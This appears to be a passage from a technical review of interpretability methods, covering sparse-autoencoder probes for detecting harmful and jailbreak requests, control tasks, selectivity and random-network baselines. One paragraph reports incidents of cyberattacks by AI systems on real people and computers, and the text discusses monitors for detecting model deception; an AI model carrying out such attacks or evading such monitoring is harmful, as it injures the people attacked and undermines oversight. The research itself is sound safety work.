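In work published in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful user requests. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, and some harmless ones contained alarming text but asked only for something like a word count. The researchers trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

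A dense linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on new ones. Single SAE features could not fit even the training examples well. Probes with about 20 features did nearly as well as the dense probe on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. The researchers had expected these probes to do better on new prompts, because they thought a few well-chosen features would not depend on accidental patterns in the training data.

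This is partly because the SAE discards information. Smith and colleagues trained another linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. Its AUC was lower than that of the probe trained on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap between SAE probes and dense probes.

These results and similar ones from other groups led the team to give SAE research a lower priority. The team still considered SAEs useful for some purposes, and they had helped in this experiment. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before training their probes, so the dense probe also benefited from what the SAE had revealed.

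### How reliable the scores are

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the measures in *SAEBench*, which now includes a sparse-probing test based on the 113 datasets. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds to measure how much the scores vary by chance. For single-feature probes, two SAEs had to differ in accuracy by about 0.035 on the original sparse-probing test for the difference to be reliable, compared with 0.004 on the test based on the 113 datasets.

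This made the larger test the most reliable measure in the audit, but even that test did not separate similar SAEs well. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, and the original single-feature test ranked a different variant first each time. The two measures that remove features from researchers' classifiers were even less reliable. In some settings their scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer, as if an untrained SAE were better. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both.

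Chanin also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. SAEs whose directions matched those features more closely tended to score higher at sparse probing, so the score reflects an SAE's quality to some degree. But in a test with 16 features, almost every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 at detecting the individual features it was wide enough to learn, while the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones was only 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. An SAE can therefore detect concepts almost perfectly even when its directions are noticeably wrong.

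### Finding patterns that nobody has labelled

In a labelled benchmark, someone has already chosen a concept and collected examples of it. This suits an ordinary probe, which learns from such examples. An SAE learns without labels, so its advantage may be in finding patterns that nobody thought to look for.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAEs this way to analyse collections of text. They passed each document through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the highest value reached by each of the 65,536 features in the model's SAE. Most of these features come with a short description of what they respond to. To compare two collections, they looked for features active in many more documents in one than in the other. A language model turned the largest differences into hypotheses, and another language model checked each document for the proposed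 property.

In answers from ten leading models, the method suggested that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities unusually often. The check confirmed this, with a difference of 20 percentage points. Comparing collections this way used roughly an eighth to a half as many tokens as asking language models to find the differences directly, and it found larger differences on average.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues hid groups of ten texts in a collection of about 1,000 documents. Each group had an odd combination of properties, such as Croatian text full of emojis. The SAE method recovered the combinations. A language model reading the same documents found them inconsistently, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the order.

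Jiang and colleagues built on earlier work that used SAEs to suggest what predicts a label. One such method, HypotheSAEs, trains an SAE on text embeddings (vectors that summarise whole texts) and turns the features that predict the label into plain-language hypotheses. Smith and colleagues list generating hypotheses about labelled texts among the encouraging uses of SAEs.

SAEs also helped Kantamneni and colleagues find faults in their datasets. In a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a feature that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority judgement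 differed from 25% of the labels. The feature outperformed a dense probe on the mislabelled sentences, but not on the whole set.

Finding these faults may not have required an SAE, since Kantamneni and colleagues later found both with logistic regression. They found the wrongly labelled sentences by checking where the classifier confidently disagreed with the label, and the punctuation problem by running the classifier on unrelated text and seeing which tokens it responded to most. They still think SAEs may have an advantage, because a single classifier combines all the patterns that predict a label into one direction, while an SAE can list several of them separately.

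None of this work depends on the features being variables the model itself uses. Jiang and colleagues say they are interpreting data, and the model that reads the documents need not be the one that wrote them. Their finding about Grok-4 came from Llama's features. It is credible because a separate check found the behaviour in Grok-4's answers, and that holds whether or not Llama uses the feature that suggested it.

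### What losing and winning can show

A set of features could match the model's variables exactly and still lose to a dense probe. Suppose a label depends on the sum of 100 independent, equally important variables, each normally distributed around zero, and is positive when the sum is above zero. A dense probe that has learned the right weights is always correct. A sparse probe with 16 of the true variables sees only part of the sum. The correlation between its part and the whole is √(16/100) = 0.4, and the best accuracy it can reach is

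1/2 + arcsin(0.4)/π ≈ 63%

The features are perfect in this example. The probe does badly because the label is not a simple function of a few of them.

"Harmful intent" may be such a label. Smith and colleagues consider this explanation and several others. The SAE may not have learned the right concepts cleanly, or it may be missing important directions. It may also represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal, in which case sparsity would not make a probe more likely to use the real signal. They suspect a mixture of causes. In hindsight, they are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of input. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise allow that the model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage.

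The losses are still evidence against a more ambitious claim, that current SAEs neatly isolate the concepts people care about and that probes using them will therefore generalise well. If that were true, SAE probes should have had a clear advantage in difficult conditions, and they did not. The features could still match the model's variables if those variables fit human labels poorly, or they may match only some of the variables. A benchmark score is not enough to distinguish either possibility from a decomposition that is simply wrong.

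Winning on these benchmarks would not prove faithfulness either. The punctuation feature reached an AUC of 0.82 because of how a dataset was assembled. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that partly random SAEs can also do well at sparse probing. Similarly, the dense probe's near-perfect score on harmful requests shows that harmful intent is decodable from Gemma's activations, but not that Gemma uses the probe's direction to decide whether to refuse.

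Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that researchers should test interpretability findings against explicit and meaningful alternative hypotheses about the model's computation. Comparing SAE features with a dense probe tests only whether another method predicts better, not whether the features reflect patterns in the data that the model doesn't use.

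### Is usefulness enough?

Some researchers respond that interpretability can succeed without finding a model's true features. Smith and colleagues are unsure whether such features exist and doubt that current SAEs come close to finding them. They argue that a good approximation of the model's computation may be enough to debug strange failures or detect deception. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the DeepMind team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment.

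Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift, according to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Another is that the company needs to investigate the causes of a series of incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers.

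For monitoring, it may be enough that a concept can be decoded from the model's activations. But people investigating an attack need evidence about how the model uses a feature, because a feature that was active during the attack might have caused it or merely accompanied it. Researchers can therefore need this evidence even if they have given up on decomposing the model completely.

Another objection to judging features by usefulness is that success on a test task may not carry over to new conditions. The living-room feature seemed to work very well until it was tried on French text. Smith and colleagues warn that one success may not extend to less carefully chosen cases, and that a method can succeed for reasons its inventors did not expect. This is a serious problem for safety work because the dangerous cases may be unlike any that researchers have collected.

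Looking for faithful features may not be the best way to make a detector more robust. On harmful requests, the dense probe generalized best, though it wasn't designed to match the model's variables. Logistic regression on dense activations also tended to do better than SAE features on the eight shifted tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues tried. So far, these tests provide no evidence that using SAE features makes a detector more robust.

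However, these tests are limited because they changed the texts but not the model. A monitor may also have to work after the model is trained further. A direct test would start with two groups of features that predict a behaviour equally well, only one of which changes the behaviour when removed. Researchers could then train the model further and see which group still predicts the behaviour.

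## Control tasks: separating what the probe learns from what the model holds

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its success may come from those examples rather than from anything the language model computed. Suppose a probe is trained to identify verbs. The activation for "run" might encode that the word is a verb. Or it might encode only that the word is "run", and the probe might have learned from its examples that "run" is usually a verb. The probe could get the same score either way. A control task measures how well a probe can do by memorising alone.

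### How the problem arose

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained probes to read grammatical tags from LSTMs, an older type of neural network that processes text one word at a time. For comparison, they also probed an untrained LSTM with random weights. That probe was only 3 percentage points less accurate than the best one at identifying parts of speech, and 8 points less accurate on a harder task with 1,327 tags.

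An untrained network has learned no grammar, so the probe must have learned it from the labelled sentences. When Zhang and Bowman trained the probes on only 1% of those sentences, the probe on the untrained network did worse than the probes on all the trained networks, and worse than giving each word its most common tag.

They suspected that probes trained on many examples were recognising nearby words and memorising which tags went with them. To check, they trained probes to name a nearby word from an activation. These probes did better on the untrained LSTM's activations than on those of any trained LSTM.

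### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to measure this kind of memorising. For parts of speech, it works as follows:

1. For each distinct word, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the context. "Run" might always count as a preposition.
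3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy on new sentences from that of the probe trained on the real tags.

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The random tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can learn them only word by word and has to guess on words missing from its training examples.

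A second task was to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. The control randomly assigned each word one of three fixed rules: attach to itself, to the first word in the sentence, or to the last.

Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on ELMo, an early language model built from LSTMs. They compared linear probes with small neural networks that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For the second task, which involves pairs of words, they used a bilinear probe instead of a linear one.

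| Probe | Parts of speech: real | Control | Selectivity | Dependencies: real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

For parts of speech, selectivity is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 for the linear probe and 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 for the probe with one hidden layer. The hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random tags. The more accurate probe is therefore less informative about ELMo, because a probe that memorises so well could have scored highly just by recognising words. The hidden layer did improve accuracy on dependencies, but the probe learned the random rules even better than the real structure.

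A probe that could have memorised every word may still have used grammatical information in the activations. When selectivity is low, we can't tell from the probe's accuracy whether it memorised the words or used that information, so the subtraction does not divide accuracy into a memorised part and a genuine part.

Making the probe smaller improved selectivity. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, accuracy on the real tags was still 97.2%, while accuracy on the random tags fell to 80.6%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

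The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The probe with a hidden layer was better at telling adjectives from nouns, but it often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suggest that it combined two clues, that the word was a name and that it looked plural. If so, the mistake came from the probe and is weak evidence of how ELMo represents names.

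Selectivity can also change how researchers compare a model's layers. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead may exist only because individual words are easier to recognise there, rather than because it represents parts of speech better.

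### Is a better probe simply a better estimate?

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea that a probe can be too good. If T is the correct tag and R the activation, then

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activation and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average loss on new examples, both in bits. In English, H(T) was 3.61 bits and the probe on BERT's activations had a loss of 0.23, so the activations hold at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.60 would show only that they hold at least 3.01 bits. Both statements are true, but the better probe gives the closer estimate. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best probe they can train, and that there is no difference between learning the task and finding the information.

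They also object to the control tasks. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the ideal solution is a lookup table from words to labels. Choosing the most selective probe therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

Their alternative is to degrade the activations rather than the labels. A "control function" c replaces each activation with a vector that depends only on the word, and the gain is

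G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R))

On the task of naming the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's activations did better than context-free word vectors in all eleven languages. The largest gain was 0.55 bits out of 4.48, in English. Most of the information the probes could extract was therefore available from the words alone.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues reject. They write the probe's loss as

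loss = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term, which is never negative, measures how far the probe's predictions q are from p, the best possible predictions given the activations. A low loss can therefore come from informative activations or from a probe that fits the task well.

Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent, but their experiments support this less clearly than they suggest. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. They call this high agreement because accuracy-based and loss-based measures correlated about as weakly with each other.

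The equation supports part of each side's case. Because the last term cannot be negative, a probe's expected loss on new data can't make the activations seem more informative than they are. But two sets of activations with the same information can give different losses if the probe fits one better than the other.

Selectivity compares how easily one kind of probe learns two tasks from the same activations. It can't measure how much information the activations contain, because if an activation reveals the word, it contains everything needed to determine the word's random label.

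### High control scores and negative selectivity

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a conflict between selectivity and another test of the same probes. They gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by a word from it, and trained a short sequence of vectors, placed before the text, to make GPT-2 output the word's tag. These vectors replaced the separate classifier used in ordinary probes. They expected this method to learn little by itself. When they replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones, the method did barely better than always guessing the most common tag, while ordinary probes did much better.

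So Li and colleagues expected the new method to fail on the control task too, but its accuracy was 74.48%, compared with 69.58% for a multilayer probe and 48.75% for a linear one. The new method therefore had the worst selectivity of the three. When they repeated the control task on the GPT-2 with random weights, its accuracy fell to 7.66%. They conclude that accuracy on a control task depends on the activations as well as on the probe. One plausible explanation is that training had made word identity easy for the method to extract from GPT-2's activations.

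Selectivity can also be misleadingly low. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for two properties of a word's place in sentence structure, at every stage of training examined in two language models. These properties depend on context, while the random labels depend only on the word's identity, which is easier to read from the activations. Selectivity for both properties still rose steadily during training, so a negative value doesn't show that a property can't be decoded.

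Selectivity values from different studies are also hard to compare. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023), Starace, Papakostas and colleagues measured a selectivity of 33 points with a multilayer probe on RoBERTa (96% accuracy on the real task and 63% on the control task), while Hewitt and Liang's multilayer probes on ELMo had a selectivity of about 4 points. But Starace and colleagues used a different dataset and 17 tags instead of 45, and they trained on the control task for the same number of steps as on the real one.

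### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a first batch of labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to compress the next one, and so on. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first batch, the total length in bits is

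L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ

where the sum covers all later labels and pᵢ is the probability that the latest probe gave to the correct one.

A dataset might have 1,000 yes-or-no labels, with the first 100 sent uncompressed at one bit each. If the probe then gives every correct answer a probability of 0.9, each remaining label takes about 0.15 bits and the total is about 237 bits. A second probe that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 until it has seen 500 labels, and then does as well as the first, needs 100 + 400 + 76 = 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second needed more examples to learn the pattern.

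Description length gave clearer results than accuracy did on ELMo's input layer, which represents each word without its context. A multilayer probe there was 93.7% accurate on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random tags, so its selectivity was negative. Yet the real tags took 173 kilobits to transmit and the random ones took 302. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

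Description length is one way to define the ease of extraction that Pimentel and colleagues wanted researchers to study.

### Choosing what to shuffle

Control tasks suit properties of words, because the same words recur in training and test data. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that it is less clear how to design one for properties of whole sentences. Researchers need to work out what else a probe might recognise, such as a company or a patient, and assign the random labels on that basis.

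Shuffling all the labels can catch some mistakes in an experiment, but it hardly tests the probe's ability to memorise. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 0.332 after such a shuffle on a three-class task, compared with 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels. Almost any probe would score about a third on new examples, however good it was at memorising, because nothing in the shuffled training labels carries over to them. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) pairs a shuffle with a classifier that uses only short strings of letters from the text, which shows how much the wording alone can predict.

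Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, designed their controls around position. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step about questions from 25 tasks, then copied single activations from that reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. An activation counted as "recovering" if the model then answered correctly. Linear probes predicted which activations were recovering, with an average AUC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

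Activations from early in the reasoning are more often recovering, so a probe might succeed just by working out an activation's position. The researchers tested this with two controls:

- The origin control gives all activations at one position the same random label. A probe can learn it only by recognising positions.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, so a probe can do better than chance only by predicting that rate.

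| Model | AUC, real labels | AUC, origin control | AUC, within-position control | Selectivity, origin | Selectivity, within-position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

The probes could recognise position to some extent, but position explained little of their success. The controls do not rule out another shortcut, recognising easy questions. Each question's activations were all in either the training data or the test data, so a probe could not succeed by memorising particular questions, but it could learn what easy questions have in common. Shuffling the labels within each question would show how much this shortcut matters, because each question would keep its success rate.

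*Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a shuffle that moves whole sequences of labels from one input to another. This preserves the typical labels at each position and the order of labels within a sequence. Control accuracy stayed at the level that position alone would give.

### A control task for share prices

In Chen and colleagues' share-price forecast, the features may reveal which company an alert is about, and the regression may have learned that some companies' shares usually rise. A control like Hewitt and Liang's, with companies in place of words, would randomly label each company "up" or "down" and keep that label in both the training and test years. The proportion of alerts labelled "up" should match the real one. A high score on these labels would show that the regression can memorise companies.

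A second control would test whether the forecast depends on news about the particular company. Researchers could give each company the full return history of another company in the same industry, so an alert about Ford might be paired with General Motors' return over the same three days. The dates have to match because shares often rise and fall together. This swap preserves market-wide movements, industry trends and the overlap between neighbouring three-day windows, but breaks the link between a company's news and its own shares. If the forecast worked almost as well after the swap, it would depend mostly on news about the market or the industry.

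The real forecast is only slightly more accurate than guessing, so a single lucky pairing of companies could be misleading. Researchers would need to repeat the swap many times and refit the regression each time. They should also run both controls separately for 10 features and for all 7,278, because the larger regression can memorise companies much more easily.

If the forecast is a number, such as the size of a return, researchers can compare errors instead of accuracies. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, did this when they predicted the locations and populations of places from language models. They calculated

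error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task)

where the control task used randomly permuted locations or populations. A value of 0 means no improvement over the control and 1 means no error. For the coordinates of cities, a multilayer probe scored 0.585 on the larger version of BERT and 0.666 on Word2Vec's static word vectors, so beating the control did not require a model that processes words in context.

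None of these controls would detect look-ahead bias. Swapping return histories would also make a forecast based on memorised prices fail, so selectivity would look high.

### A control task for a diagnosis

Medical datasets often contain many records from each person. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (2019), Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues tested whether classifiers for Parkinson's disease were recognising people instead of the disease. They used voice recordings and tapping exercises collected by smartphone, and split each person's records between the training and test data, a common practice that they wanted to examine. They then shuffled the diagnoses between people, so that all of a person's records still shared one label, whether or not it was correct.

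For 22 people with at least 100 voice recordings each, the shuffled diagnoses gave an AUC of about 0.95. The real diagnoses scored in the middle of the range for shuffled ones, so the classifier was mostly recognising voices. With the tapping data, the real diagnoses scored higher than almost all the shuffled ones, so that classifier had also learned something about the disease. Shuffling each recording's label separately would have hidden the problem, because the classifier could no longer have memorised one label for each person.

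*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* describes the same problem with movement data. When children's records appeared in both the training and test data, classifiers could identify every child. Chaibub Neto and colleagues recommend keeping all of a person's records in either the training data or the test data, which prevents this shortcut. Goodfire also avoided it by testing its Alzheimer's measurements on a separate group of people.

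Even then, a shuffle has to preserve other differences between patients and controls. Suppose a study has 40 patients and 40 controls from two clinics, with 30 of the patients and 10 of the controls from the first clinic and the rest from the second. A classifier that detects only the clinic, perhaps from how it stored the blood, has an AUC of 0.75. If researchers shuffle diagnoses among all 80 people, the average AUC falls to about 0.5, so the classifier appears to have a selectivity of 0.25. If they shuffle only within each clinic, the AUC stays at 0.75 and selectivity is zero, which is correct because the classifier detects nothing about the disease.

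A control task for Alzheimer's should therefore shuffle diagnoses only among people of similar age and the same sex whose samples came from the same clinic and processing batch. It should keep the same number of patients and controls in each group, and repeat every step that used the diagnoses, including feature selection. This would still miss leaks specific to individual patients. For example, if a hospital record contains an order for comfort care, shuffling deaths between patients breaks the link between the order and the death, so a probe that relies on the order will look highly selective.

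### Selectivity and use

A good control task can rule out that a probe merely memorised words, companies or patients. It can't show that the model uses the property, because it changes only the labels and the probe's training. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which probes could learn to predict a property that had the same value in all of the models' training examples and so could not help the models with their task.

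Evidence is mixed on whether models tend to use properties that are easy to extract. Belinkov cites one study in which properties with shorter description lengths were more likely to guide a model's predictions. Another study found that the layers where probes did best were not always the ones that mattered when researchers trained the model further on the same task.

Even a selective probe's weights can be a poor guide to the model's activations. In Mehrafarin and Konstas' study, the cosine similarity between the probes' weights and the direction along which recovering and failed activations differed was typically only about 0.3 for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen. A linear probe may give weight to some numbers only because they cancel noise in others. The researchers therefore used the average activations in each group, not the probes' weights, to build the directions for changing the models' answers.

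## Baselines with random networks and random feature directions

Control tasks randomise the labels, but researchers can also keep the real labels and randomise the model or the SAE. If a method scores as well on a model that has learned nothing as it does on the trained model, the score does not measure what the trained model learned.

An early use of this test was on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. As Kantamneni and colleagues recount, Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that randomising the model and the labels in its dataset left many aspects of the maps unchanged. The maps were not faithful to the model, even though they looked like plausible explanations.

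Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some places appeared to "predict" the emotional content of the photographs. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a BERT model whose weights were all random. A simple probe on its activations could still predict, to some extent, whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

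A network with random weights still retains information about the words in a review, and the probe could use that information. Méloux and colleagues point out that false findings are hardest to catch when they are large compared with chance but not compared with a random network. A probe should therefore have to beat both chance and the random network's score.

### Language models with random weights

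In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to SAEs. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained separate SAEs on five versions of each.

| Version | What the researchers changed | What remains of training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Everything |
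| Re-randomised | Replaced all weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance in each weight matrix | Only the scale of the weights |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, but kept the vectors that stand for tokens at the input and output | The token vectors and the scale of the weights |
| Step 0 | Used the weights the model had before training | Nothing |
| Noise control | Kept the trained weights, but gave every occurrence of a token a new random input vector | The weights, but the model can't tell which token it is reading |

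For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 features and had a Llama model describe each one from the texts that activated it most. They then gave the model new texts with some tokens marked, and it used the description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. They scored these judgements with an AUC.

The noise control scored close to chance, as expected. The description scores of the trained and randomised models were much closer to each other. The gap between them narrowed as the models grew, and on the largest model their results overlapped. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and randomised models about equally well.

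By several measures, the re-randomised models resembled the trained model more than the step-0 models did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because re-randomising preserved the scale of the weights. Comparing a trained model only with its starting weights may therefore be too weak a baseline.

The description score also did not always fall when an SAE was poor. One SAE on Pythia-1B had only twice as many features as the activation has dimensions, instead of 64 times as many, and only four features were active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the usual SAEs, but its descriptions scored about as well. The score did fall sharply in later layers when an SAE had too little training data.

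### Why a random network has readable features

The noise control suggests an explanation. In every other version, a token has the same input vector each time it appears. A random network scrambles that vector consistently, so an SAE can still find a direction for the token.

Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few active causes z, each with its own direction, so that x = Dz. Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W gives

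Wx = (WD)z

In Wx, the causes have new directions, but the same few causes are active. An SAE that could find them in x may therefore also find them in Wx.

Real networks include non-linear steps, so this argument covers only part of what they do. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with a ReLU step, the outputs also looked sparse, even when the inputs were plain noise. Some of the sparse structure that SAEs find may therefore come from the network's architecture, though the researchers leave open how much.

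An SAE trained on a random network may be describing it correctly, because the network does carry information about tokens and a feature for one token reflects that. Heap and colleagues accept this. They conclude only that a high average description score is not enough to show that the features came from learning, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

Many real-world outcomes can be predicted partly from individual words. If an alert contains "downgrade", even a random network could preserve that word well enough for a regression to learn that it often goes with falling prices.

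### What separated trained from random models

The features themselves did differ. One feature from a re-randomised Pythia-6.9B responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its automatic description suggested a concept (people or entities with authority over something), but the feature picked out only a token.

To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activity over different tokens:

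H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token t in its most strongly activating texts. With logarithms to base 2, a feature active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits. One equally active on "option", "future", "swap" and "warrant" has an entropy of 2 bits.

In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, so later features were less tied to single tokens. In randomised models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. The noise control had the highest entropy of all, but nobody could describe its features, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. An average score over all features does not reveal whether a model has such features, because simple single-token features also score well.

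Bricken and colleagues had reported a similar difference in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its features responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". They could not find sensible interpretations for others, which responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code. They concluded that training had created richer structure in the activations than the distribution of tokens alone would produce.

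Bricken and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Heap and colleagues, since both groups found mostly single-token features in random networks. Bricken and colleagues reached their conclusion by inspecting the features, while the description score rates single-token features as highly as abstract ones. Model size may also have contributed to the difference, since the scores distinguished random from trained models better when the models were small.

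The contrast between trained and random networks is clearer in chess than in language. Heap and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a transformer trained on chess games than from a random one. They suggest this is because meaningful concepts in language tend to be rare, which suits SAEs, while useful chess concepts need not be. Another likely reason is that a single move in a game record is seldom enough to determine the position on the board. A network has to combine many moves to detect that a knight is attacking two pieces, and random weights are unlikely to do that. Random baselines should therefore be weakest on tasks that require computation over the whole input.

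Two recent studies found other measures that separate trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for features in the raw activation values, without an SAE. Average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 in three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in random versions of them. None of 175 candidates reached the threshold of 0.75 in the random Qwen and Gemma models, and 11 did in the random Mistral model. The random models' average scores stayed above 0.5 because similar token vectors remain somewhat similar after passing through random weights.

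Gerasimov and colleagues compared a trained GPT-2 with a random one by checking which features reappeared when they retrained the SAE with different seeds. A large share of the trained model's features recurred in nearly every run. That share was much smaller in the random model, although many of its features still had descriptions that scored well. Recurrence can therefore be used to identify a random network even when description scores are high.

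### SAEs with frozen random parts

A network with random weights tests whether the language model's training matters. A frozen baseline tests whether the SAE's training matters. The language model stays fully trained, but part of the SAE keeps random values, or values close to them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* introduces three such baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** every feature has a fixed random direction. The encoder, which decides when the feature is active, can learn freely.
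- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder can learn freely.
- **Frozen encoder:** random vectors decide which inputs activate each feature. Training can adjust only the threshold for activity and the feature's direction in the decoder.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 features. The researchers compared the baselines with full SAEs on four measures, including how accurately an AI model could use a feature's description to tell which texts activate the feature. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure. The soft-frozen SAE scored about 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the full SAE. The soft-frozen SAE had features for future deadlines and for words that express kindness, among others. Only about 30% of the features in the SAE with a frozen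 encoder scored above 0.7.

The table gives the other three measures for one SAE design, BatchTopK, with about 160 features active at a time. Sparse probing used the single best feature for each concept.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
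| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Causal editing tests whether researchers can change one fact without changing others. They take the features active on "Paris", replace some of their values with those from "Tokyo", and let the model continue the text. Ideally, the model outputs that Paris is in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The researchers train a mask on examples to choose which features to replace. The score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others unchanged.

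*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* summarises its results as baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, against 0.72 on both for the full SAE. The two baseline scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the full SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder was the best baseline at probing but much worse at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse.

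The full SAEs also did better more often than the word "match" suggests. The researchers tested the differences across two SAE designs and three layers, including one from Llama-3-8B, with three seeds each. Full SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing, and all 30 on variance explained.

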